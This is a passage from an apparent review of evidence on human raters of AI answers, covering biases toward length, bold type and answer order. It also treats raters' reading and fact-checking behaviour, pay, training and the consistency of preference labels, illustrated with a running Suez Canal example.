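Length and layout are easier to measure than tone, and much larger collections of human votes exist for them. The French government runs a website called compar:IA, where anybody can type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French conversations. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use:

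P(A wins) = sigmoid( q(A) − q(B) + Σ γ · Δ )

Here q is the general strength of the model that wrote an answer, Δ is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the amount of bold type, and γ is the weight of that feature. The sum runs over all features. Strong models may also use more bold type, so without q, the weight of bold type would include some of the effect of model strength.

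With all the features included, a difference of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. The effects on a single vote are modest. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. But the effects add up over many votes, and adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more in the ranking.

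Length mattered most when answers were short. Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among answers of below-median length, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive.

These findings don't prove that voters were mistaken, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold type may help a reader find the main point. If style only misled people, adjusting for it should bring the rankings closer to models' results on capability tests. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, the rankings matched the results of all seven tests they used slightly less well, although each difference could have been due to chance. They conclude that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

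One pattern in the votes does fit the idea that first impressions sway people. Responses with more bold type had 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when people continued the conversation before voting. The figure for varied vocabulary, which a person notices only by reading, fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who continue a conversation may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the comparison cannot show that further reading weakened the appeal of bold type.

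Smaller studies have found mixed evidence that raters prefer longer answers. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that human raters chose the longer answer in 52% of comparisons, while GPT-4 chose it in 56% and ChatGPT in 63%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, reports that its Hindi-speaking raters chose longer answers especially often. It also warns that longer answers differ in content, so these choices don't show that raters preferred length itself.

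### First or second place

There is only weak evidence that human raters favour whichever answer comes first, as satisficing and anchoring would both lead them to do. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 raters and had three of them judge each of 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's collection. They randomised which answer appeared on the left and found no preference for the first or second answer. With nearly 3,000 choices, they would probably have noticed if one position had won even 53% of the time.

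Professional ratings also show a lean of about that size, but towards the second answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters for an NVIDIA collection preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Ratings in the remaining tasks averaged out to no preference, so the second answer won about 53% of the decided comparisons. The researchers suggest that raters may have favoured what they read last, or that the second answers may have been better because they came from stronger models more often.

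The second answer also came out ahead more often in the separate helpfulness ratings, in 39.3% of tasks compared with 33.9% for the first. The second answers may have been better, but the order could also have affected these ratings, because raters again had both answers in front of them.

Koo and colleagues showed human raters each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often they chose the same position both times. A rater who clicked at random would choose the first position twice in about 25% of pairs and the second position twice in another 25%, while a rater with firm preferences would do neither. For the position that raters chose twice more often, the rate was 20%. If the rate for the other position was close to zero, raters favored one position. If it was also close to 20%, they were merely inconsistent.

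The same raters were more open to suggestion. When they were shown a made-up statistic that most people preferred one of the answers, they chose that answer in 47% of cases, compared with the 25% that Koo and colleagues calculated for random choice. An irrelevant remark about one of the systems, such as that it likes oranges and apples, had less effect, at 35%.

Two large datasets are weak evidence that the order of answers doesn't affect raters, even though each shows a nearly even split between first and second answers. In the compar:IA votes, the first model won 49.94% of the time, which Zilinskas and colleagues link to how the published data were balanced. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports that people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, and attributes this to random ordering. If the researchers shuffled the answers after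 people had chosen, the figure would be half regardless of which position people favoured.

AI judges often show much larger order effects than people do, and the direction varies. In tests by Koo and colleagues in 2023, a model called Baize chose whichever answer came second, in both orders, for 95% of pairs, while Falcon chose whichever came first for 74%. In *PRIMEAPE*, newer judges favoured the first answer on average, more strongly in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favoured the second. Because the direction depends on the model and the language, these results are a poor guide to how order affects people.

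### Whether the opening words sway people

A related claim is that the first few words of an answer influence the verdict too much. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), which describes the French website, calls this "prefix bias" and lists it among effects that mostly reflect human judgement. It cites *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) in support, but Kumar and colleagues tested reward models, and their prefixes were statements of identity.

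In one study, researchers added a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of an answer and had reward models compare the two versions. One model, trained on users' votes on comments in a legal advice forum, preferred an answer that began "I am a woman." to the identical answer without the sentence about 99% of the time. When only the worse of two different answers began with that sentence, the model picked the better answer about 18 percentage points less often than when neither answer had a prefix.

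Kumar and colleagues found such effects in every type of model they trained, which they take as a sign that the bias came from the data. The data came from human votes, so the bias may reflect a human preference. But no voter compared an answer with and without the extra opening sentence, and a reward model can learn an accidental association that no voter cared about. The experiment is therefore not evidence that openings sway people.

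### What raters read before they choose

Tracking which words raters read gives better evidence on the influence of openings. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, and recorded every movement. Raters rarely skipped the beginning of an answer, but skipped more and more words towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and about 16 in the one they chose. The researchers conclude that raters often decide before they finish reading.

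In the Suez pair, a rater who stopped reading answer B early would still see the date 1869 but would miss the last sentence, which explains where answer A's wrong date came from.

A rater may stop reading B because A has satisfied her, which would be premature acceptance, or because B's opening is plainly bad. De Langis and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, stopping early is a sensible way to save time. They also found no order effect, which counts against the idea that raters commonly settle for the first acceptable answer.

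Their records of rereading give some support to the idea that raters look for confirmation. Raters returned to some part of the text in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74.0% returned to their chosen answer last. The researchers think raters may prefer to confirm that their choice is good rather than check that the other answer is bad. Rereading an answer may also have led them to choose it.

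Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm the ratings. But agreement is a poor test of that because it does not measure accuracy. The blurred screen may also have encouraged skipping, since some people who tried it complained that it slowed them down.

Votes alone cannot show how often people choose without reading. Termignon and colleagues say that some visitors to the French website may not read both answers carefully, but the researchers cannot observe this. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a careless vote often looks the same as an arbitrary vote between two answers that are hard to tell apart.

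*OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) tracked people's eyes as they read preferred and rejected answers. It used answers that earlier raters had ranked far apart, which makes differences in reading easier to detect but leaves out close comparisons, where a hasty choice is most likely to be wrong. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded gaze and mouse movements while people talked with models, but told them to ask non-factual questions, so it is not designed to show whether they overlooked a false statement.

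The evidence that raters approve wrong answers too early therefore comes from combining different experiments. Hosking and colleagues know which texts contained errors but not how much of each text a rater read before approving it, while De Langis and colleagues know what their raters read but not which answer was correct. A direct test would record both for the same choice. With the Suez pair, an experimenter could blur the text, randomise the order, and count how many raters chose A before uncovering the date in B.

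## Whether raters skip the check or cannot do it: pay, time and training

A rater who approves answer A in the Suez pair has missed a wrong date. She may not have looked it up, or she may have looked and failed to find the mistake. Let c be the probability that a rater checks an answer, and d the probability that a check exposes an error when there is one. She catches the error only if both happen, so:

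share of errors missed = 1 − c · d

As a hypothetical example, if a rater checks half the time (c = 0.5) and a check catches an error 60% of the time (d = 0.6), she misses 70% of errors. She would miss 46% if she checked 90% of the time, 55% if her checks caught errors 90% of the time, and 19% with both improvements.

Suppose gold labels show that a rater accepts 70% of wrong answers. The employer cannot tell from this figure whether the rater checks only 30% of answers and catches every error in those, or checks every answer and misses 70% of the errors. Better pay or more time could help a great deal in the first case, but in the second the rater needs more skill or an easier check.

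Pay and time mainly affect c, and skill mainly affects d, but the effects overlap. Extra time can make a check more thorough, and a rater who expects to fail may not attempt it. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A rater who rejects every answer misses no errors, so an experiment has to count both missed errors and false alarms.

### Checking an AI system's figures

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues counted both. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports, one per screen, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) They marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without an AI system, and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with such tables. Experts had already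 established the right figures, so the researchers could score every verdict.

The researchers varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to click.
- For half, the first three suggestions were all right. For the other half, they were all wrong.
- Half learned before they started that the most accurate 10% would get a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

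Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four had a wrong suggestion and three had a right one, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Average accuracy was 66% to 68%.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to either kind of mistake. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. It averaged 7.5 pence a person, less than 4% of the fee, so the result is little evidence of what a substantial payment for each error caught would do.

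The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no difference either. People who had seen three wrong figures judged the next seven about as well as people who had seen three right ones. This counts against the idea that an early impression of a source anchors every later judgement of it. The suggested figures may still have influenced people's judgements, but the study couldn't test this because every participant saw a suggestion on every screen. A test would need a group who read the tables without suggestions, which the researchers say they were unable to include.

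The extra work of typing in the right figure made people more reluctant to answer "incorrect", whether or not that answer was right. Beck and colleagues report in their abstract that the requirement "increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions", but people also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement than without it (68% against 66%), but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time spent.

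The balance between the two effects depends on the tables. One correct suggestion, from a BlackBerry report, looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways, and only 21% of people accepted it. Someone who had become more reluctant to reject figures would do better on that table without understanding it any better. If nearly all the suggestions had been wrong, the same reluctance would have lowered accuracy.

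### Which errors people missed

The best evidence on ability is which kinds of error people caught. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although these rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

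The formula gives rough bounds on c and d. If everyone who caught a spelling error did so by checking, c was at least 0.82 on those screens. People can't know what kind of error a figure contains before they check it. If they therefore checked the other screens equally often, d for the rule-based errors was at most 0.31 / 0.82, or about 0.38. Under these assumptions, most people checked, but most of their checks missed the rule-based errors.

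The results could also mean that some people did the easy check and skipped the hard one, since comparing a figure with a table takes a few seconds and working through the rules takes longer. In the Suez pair, this would be like confirming that de Lesseps built the canal but not checking the date. People who rejected suggestions at random would also have caught some errors without checking. Nobody saw more than seven wrong suggestions across all the types of error, so each percentage is based on very few tables.

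Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, but it doesn't show whether raters skipped the check or couldn't do it. Only 1,230 participants had taken the attitude survey, a week before the task. Among them, those who favoured AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. Sceptics may have checked more often, or they may just have been readier to answer "incorrect", which was the right answer for four of the seven tables. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. Beck and colleagues think a company should expect similar performance if it hires American raters online without asking about their attitudes.

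### Time spent and time allowed

If raters miss errors because they hurry, slower raters should be more accurate. Beck and colleagues report two results on this that seem to conflict. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). But when the researchers divided people into four equal groups by time and included these groups in the regression, spending longer was associated with higher accuracy and fewer missed errors, though also with more rejections of correct figures.

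Both results can be true. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few extreme values can distort it. For example, someone who leaves a screen open over lunch is recorded as extremely slow, even though she did no extra checking. The grouped analysis limits her effect because it counts her only as one member of the slowest quarter. The regression also compares people of similar age and attitude. The researchers don't say which of these differences explains the discrepancy.

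Neither result shows that giving people more time would help, because the participants chose their own pace, and careful people may both take longer and make fewer errors. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a screen when the suggestion was wrong and 55 when it was right, which suggests that wrong suggestions did not make them pause. Someone who notices a conflict between the figure and the table would probably stop to look again, but may also save time by skipping the rest of the check once they have found a mistake.

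Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and others (2022) in which people who had less time to decide anchored more on an AI system's suggestion. Participants in Beck and colleagues' own study had no strict time limit, so they could choose their own pace.

Paying raters for each pair of answers they check can limit the time they spend on it. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues on confident tone, raters earned £0.60 per pair. At that rate, a rater who spends three minutes on each pair earns £12 an hour, and one who spends ten minutes earns £3.60. A rater on an hourly wage loses no pay by looking up a date, unless her employer also tracks how many pairs she completes. Raising the rate per pair increases everyone's earnings but still rewards speed. This may partly explain why higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels in the earlier studies that Beck and colleagues review.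 The studies of performance pay in the same review had conflicting results.

### Fatigue and distress

Raters may change what they approve the longer they do the job, even when they are not rushed on any comparison. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables are too few to show whether this happens. Their software also did not record the order in which each person saw the tables.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, are concerned with distress more than tiredness. They suggest that people who work for long periods under strain, for example because they read about self-harm and abuse, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose a rater in her normal state would choose the more comforting answer with probability p₀, and strain adds δ to that probability. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters under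 strain, the average probability of choosing that answer is:

p = p₀ + f · δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the share of raters who choose it rises by three percentage points. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and do not claim to have shown an effect.

They predict that the more distressing material a rater has read, the more she will prefer validating answers. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which companies keep private. Finding that individual raters' choices stayed stable through a session and over the months, after accounting for changes in the prompts and instructions, would weaken their idea. If the choices did drift, the cause might still be something else, such as boredom or growing familiarity with the task.

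Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw their evidence on working conditions mainly from content moderation, where people remove violent or abusive material from websites. Public reports describe high daily volumes, insecure contracts, low pay and little mental health support. Preference raters often work for the same kind of outside contractor, and some workers may move between the two jobs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that direct evidence on preference raters is limited.

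The limited evidence from raters themselves is more favourable, but their employers collected it. Ouyang and colleagues report that when OpenAI surveyed the InstructGPT raters, 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that the pay was fair, and six found the work repetitive. The survey was voluntary, and about half of the raters did not respond.

### How companies choose and instruct raters

Companies have mostly tried to improve ratings by screening raters and giving them better instructions. OpenAI's early projects are the best documented. For InstructGPT, applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they knew well enough to spot offensive material about. OpenAI compared the flags and rankings with its researchers' own. Most of this tested sensitivity to harmful content. Only the ranking test could show, indirectly,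 whether an applicant noticed false statements. Screening also didn't make raters more consistent, since the group that OpenAI hired without a test agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did.

The instructions affected what counted as a mistake. When OpenAI collected training labels, it told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order for the final evaluations. A rater labeling training data could therefore have known the right date, chosen answer A, and still followed her instructions.

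WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited its sources, needed raters who could judge long answers with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that most of the 56 contractors had a university degree. Contractors received a video and a detailed instruction document, and new raters did a paid trial of a few hours in which OpenAI checked their work by hand. They were paid by the hour, and a comparison took them about ten minutes on average, more than three times as long as a typical pair in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

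OpenAI also made the check easier by having raters judge whether each claim had support, either from a reliable reference in the answer or from common knowledge. Raters didn't have to research whether the answer was true, which Nakano and colleagues considered difficult and subjective. This raises d in the formula by replacing a hard check with one that most careful readers can do. But a claim can pass even if its reference is wrong. If answer A cited a page that gave 1859 as the opening date, a rater could accept the date in good faith.

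Even this procedure let raters take shortcuts. For most of the project, they had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could give just the final verdict in the rest. OpenAI used only the final verdict for training.

WebGPT's researchers and all of its raters judged the same set of about 100 comparisons. The researchers agreed with the raters 74% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two people had a preference. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another at nearly the same rate. The two tasks differ too much to conclude that WebGPT's extra care was wasted, but the similar rates are no evidence that spending ten minutes on a comparison and following a long manual lead raters to the same verdict.

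NVIDIA's collections show how practice has changed since then. About 200 raters worked on *HelpSteer* (2023), after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. At least two people then reviewed each rating. *HelpSteer2* (2024) had about 1,000 raters, and NVIDIA and its contractor threw out roughly half of the ratings. For the 2025 collection, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

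More recent projects also combine qualifications with attention checks. The 46 contractors who graded documents for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject and earned $35 an hour. A separate team could exclude anyone who failed attention checks or often disagreed with the others. It excluded one person, and including that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

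Attention checks and degree requirements address different causes of rater error. An attention check, such as the mismatched answers that Hosking and colleagues planted, catches raters who aren't reading, but attentive raters can still miss factual errors. A degree requirement is meant to select raters with the ability to check answers, but it helps only when the question falls within the rater's subject. A rater doesn't learn when the Suez Canal opened by studying physics, although her degree may make her better at finding out.

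*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a large collection of preference data, provides some direct evidence that ability matters. Its researchers had people relabel pairs that already had verified labels. On objective tasks, people working without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, compared with 87% when people guided a language model that did the labelling. On other tasks the two methods were almost equal, at 76% and 77%. The researchers also found pairs, especially in mathematics and programming, for which non-specialists could not easily tell which answer was better. A gap on objective tasks alone suggests that raters lacked knowledge, because merely careless raters would probably lose accuracy on both kinds of task. This isn't proof, since the language model may also have saved people effort.

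### Whether training makes raters more accurate

If raters fail because they lack skill, employers can try to teach it. Three methods from other fields are candidates.

Frame-of-reference training comes from research on how managers rate employees. Trainees learn what each quality means, see examples of good and poor performance, rate some cases themselves and then discuss how their ratings differ from an expert's. For language model answers, the trainer might show that one wrong date in an otherwise good answer is a serious factual error and explain how much it should lower the rating. This should help raters who interpret "better" differently, but it won't help a rater find out that the date is wrong.

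In calibration on gold items, raters judge pairs with known answers and find out after each one whether they were right. The feedback matters most because raters otherwise seldom learn that they have approved an error. Many projects use gold items only to decide whom to hire or dismiss, which changes who does the rating but does not train the raters.

A "consider the opposite" instruction is meant to reduce premature closure by having people think of reasons why their first judgement might be wrong before they commit to it. A rater who has settled on answer A would have to consider what would be true if B were right, and might then notice that B's second sentence explains where A's date came from. Following the instruction takes time, and a tired rater can comply by writing a sentence that gives no real reason.

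Long training doesn't guarantee good labels. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes linguistics students who spent a whole semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. Their agreement was still too low for the labels to be a reliable basis for training a classifier. The paper attributes this partly to its guidelines, which did not say whether to mark implied evaluations as well as explicit ones. All the students were also working in a second language.

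Instructions may also change how raters describe their judgements without changing the judgements. NVIDIA told raters in an earlier data collection to focus on the substance of an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report that only 5.9% of those raters' written reasons mentioned style, such as politeness, and they take this as a sign that the guidance worked. But raters told to judge substance know which reasons their employer wants to read. They may also be unaware of what swayed them, like the people who chose among identical stockings.

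The 2025 collection may contain another example. Raters from one contractor mostly called one answer clearly "better", while raters from a second contractor, who handled languages other than English, more often called the two about equal or only slightly different. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor had taught its raters to give firmer verdicts, though the prompts also differed. Giving a firmer verdict does not make a rater more accurate if they have not looked up the date.

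### Teaching raters a rule

The clearest experiment on training raters used simple computer games. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people two short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid and asked which they preferred. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers tried to teach people one of two rules for choosing.

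The first rule, called partial return, adds up the points on the path shown. The second, called regret, looks at how much worse the vehicle's decisions were than the best possible ones:

regret = Σ ( V*(s) − Q*(s, a) )

Here V*(s) is the number of points the vehicle could still earn by playing perfectly from position s, and Q*(s, a) is the number it could still earn by first making move a and then playing perfectly. A perfect move has zero regret.

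The two rules can disagree. In an invented example, two paths of three moves start from the same square, nine moves from the destination. The first collects a coin but ends ten moves away, and the second collects nothing but ends six moves away. The first path scores higher on points so far, −2 to −3. But assuming there are no other coins, the vehicle can expect 40 more points after the first path and 44 after the second, for totals of 38 and 41. The second path is therefore better under the regret rule.

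In the training experiment, people learned how to calculate one of the two quantities, saw a worked example and practised with feedback. A control group learned only the game. Each group had ten people, who each judged 50 pairs. Training in either quantity brought people's choices significantly closer to the rule they had learned. However, the statistical test compared individual labels, and one person's 50 labels are not independent, so the result is less certain than its p-value of below 0.01 suggests.

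The researchers then trained reward models on the labels. Labels from people who learned the regret rule led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's labels did. Labels from people who learned partial return led to comparatively poor play, even though these people followed their rule more closely than the control group did. Training can therefore make raters consistent with a rule and still produce a worse model if the rule is a bad guide to what the developer wants.

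The training also transferred unevenly to a new task. In a further experiment, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game with a spaceship. Those taught partial return continued to follow it, but those taught the regret rule did no better than the control group. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating and applying the rule, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a hard rule and then a new game had tired them out. Rating work has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since every prompt can bring a new subject.

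The experiment shows that people can learn a criterion, which is part of what a rater needs, but it doesn't show that training helps them find errors. The players knew exactly what everything on the grid was worth, whereas the rater of the Suez pair doesn't know the date and can't learn it from a rule for weighing accuracy against completeness.

### What raters believe about the model

A briefing can change raters' choices without improving their effort or skill. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues had people compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair had one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

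People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen the good driving about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group, out of 259 participants, and used only answers they had marked as extremely confident.

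The people who had seen the crash did not choose wrongly, because a fast route close to a cliff is a good choice only for a car that steers perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge with an accurate idea of what the trained system will be able to do. In a computer simulation with four levels of clumsiness, labels based on an accurate belief gave the best results at three levels. At the fourth, labels from a rater who wrongly assumed perfect control did better.

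This seems to conflict with the emissions experiment, in which three wrong suggestions in a row had no effect on later answers. The results may differ because the questions do. Whether a fast route is wise depends on the driver, but the AI system's reliability doesn't affect whether a table contains a certain figure. Similarly, telling the rater of the Suez pair that the model often invents dates wouldn't change the right answer. It might make her more likely to check, but the emissions experiment gives little reason to count on that.

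### An experiment to separate effort from ability

The emissions task was easier than preference rating in that it gave people a single figure and asked whether it was right. The equivalent for the Suez pair would be "The canal opened in 1859, according to the AI. Is this correct?" A rater who sees two whole answers has to decide for herself that the date is worth checking, so results from the emissions task may overstate how often raters check.

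A better experiment would mix pairs with a known error in one answer with pairs that have no errors, so that researchers could count false alarms. It would randomly assign raters to two changes. The first would make everyone check by locking the choice until they entered the canal's opening date and a source for it. The second would make the check easy for anyone who tried it by putting a short, reliable passage with the date one click away. The table shows the share of errors three invented raters would miss if both changes worked perfectly. Each rater misses 70% at the start.

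| Rater | Everyone checks | Every check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skips most checks (c = 0.3, d = 1) | 0% | 70% |
| Does some of both (c = 0.5, d = 0.6) | 40% | 50% |
| Checks everything but often fails (c = 1, d = 0.3) | 70% | 0% |

Real results would be less clear-cut, because making the check easier also leads more raters to do it. Recording who opened the passage would show how much this happened. A third change could test the effect of pay by adding a bonus for each error found and a deduction for each false alarm, with the bonus large enough to pay for the extra time checking takes. If raters then searched more but caught no more errors, they would lack skill rather than motivation.

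After each choice, the researchers should also ask the rater which year is right. A rater who answers "1869" but chose answer A found the error and decided it mattered less than the rest of the answer, so a bonus or a course in fact-checking would not change her label.

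## Whether a rating records a preference the rater would stand by

Suppose the rater of the Suez pair chooses answer A, and a week later her employer shows her the same two answers again. If she approved A before checking the date, she may now choose B. She may also choose A again, either because she still hasn't checked or because she thinks one wrong year matters little. Most rating projects show a rater each pair only once, so we can't tell from their data which would happen.

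How likely a rater is to stand by a label depends on whether it reflects a settled preference. Some labels are non-attitudes, given without any real opinion, like many of the political answers that Converse analysed. Others record constructed preferences, an idea that Ghafouri and colleagues take from a 1995 article by Paul Slovic. He argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options in mind and build one when asked, from whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A settled preference, by contrast, stays the same over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

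### Four tests of a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests, each of which changes something that shouldn't matter to a person with a settled preference.

| What changes | In the Suez pair | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Show the same pair a week later | The rater had no real preference |
| Wording | Ask which answer "assists the user" instead of which is "helpful" | She built her preference from the wording |
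| Order | Put answer B first | Satisficing or anchoring |
| Item | Show another fluent answer with a wrong date | She has no settled view on how much errors count |

Raters can pass all four tests and still be wrong. A rater who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will choose the more confident answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a valid rating but not sufficient.

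They suggest that a project on a modest budget make 5% to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If 10,000 labels cost $5,000, repeating 5% of them adds $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch extreme cases but not to grade individuals. If a rater made the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats, the true rate at which she repeats her choices could be from about 48% to 85%, so she could be guessing.

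*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check a rater's consistency without repeating any comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The proposal is theoretical, and a single set of three comparisons is a weak test. Only two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so someone who clicks at random passes 75% of the time. The check also misses a rater who always picks the longer answer, because ranking answers by length is perfectly consistent.

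### One reply, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the time test to PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored models' replies on a 100-point scale. They paired replies that the same person had scored on similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs. But they matched the prompts and not the replies, and a person may have good reason to score two different replies differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and in 44 of those the same model had written both.

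The researchers examined these 44 cases, in which the two scores differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person, for example, scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

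Another four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task. In one, the model had only repeated the user's words, and the rater scored the reply 91 one time and 50 another. The 91 is hard to explain unless the rater approved the reply without reading it properly. This makes it one of the clearest examples of premature acceptance in these datasets. The researchers counted the last case as a real but unsettled view about politics.

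The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a preference about such content, so their finding that all the inconsistent scores for greetings were non-attitudes partly results from their method. They also put seven of the eight factual cases in this category, including an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache (a container that players of an outdoor game hide and search for), which one person scored 89 and 15. That rater may have had no opinion, or may have misjudged the facts only one of the two times. Context may also explain some inconsistent scores, because PRISM's raters scored replies as part of a conversation, and the same words can be more useful in one conversation than in another.

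The 44 cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

### One request, two wordings

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but the researchers identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. When they compared each rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

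Raters' consistency varied across the three pairs. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and one person scored them 100 and 0. The wording seems to have moved many raters' scores in the same direction, and adding raters would not correct that shift. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The individual differences almost cancelled out, as random errors would.

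The software questions may not be equivalent, however. One said that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asked for "detailed steps". Without repeats of identical questions, nobody knows how much the scores would have changed if the wording had stayed the same.

In four further pairs, one researcher judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of these comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is hard to think of a set of values that would explain this, although another researcher might have judged the pairs differently.

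### What a consistency filter removes

To compare raters across the whole PluriHarms dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her scores

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents this gap as the increase in the mean rating after filtering out the less consistent half. That increase would be about 6.6 points if both halves contributed equally to the original average.

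The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Since both kinds of panel changed some verdicts, part of the effect probably comes from prompts on which raters were almost evenly divided.

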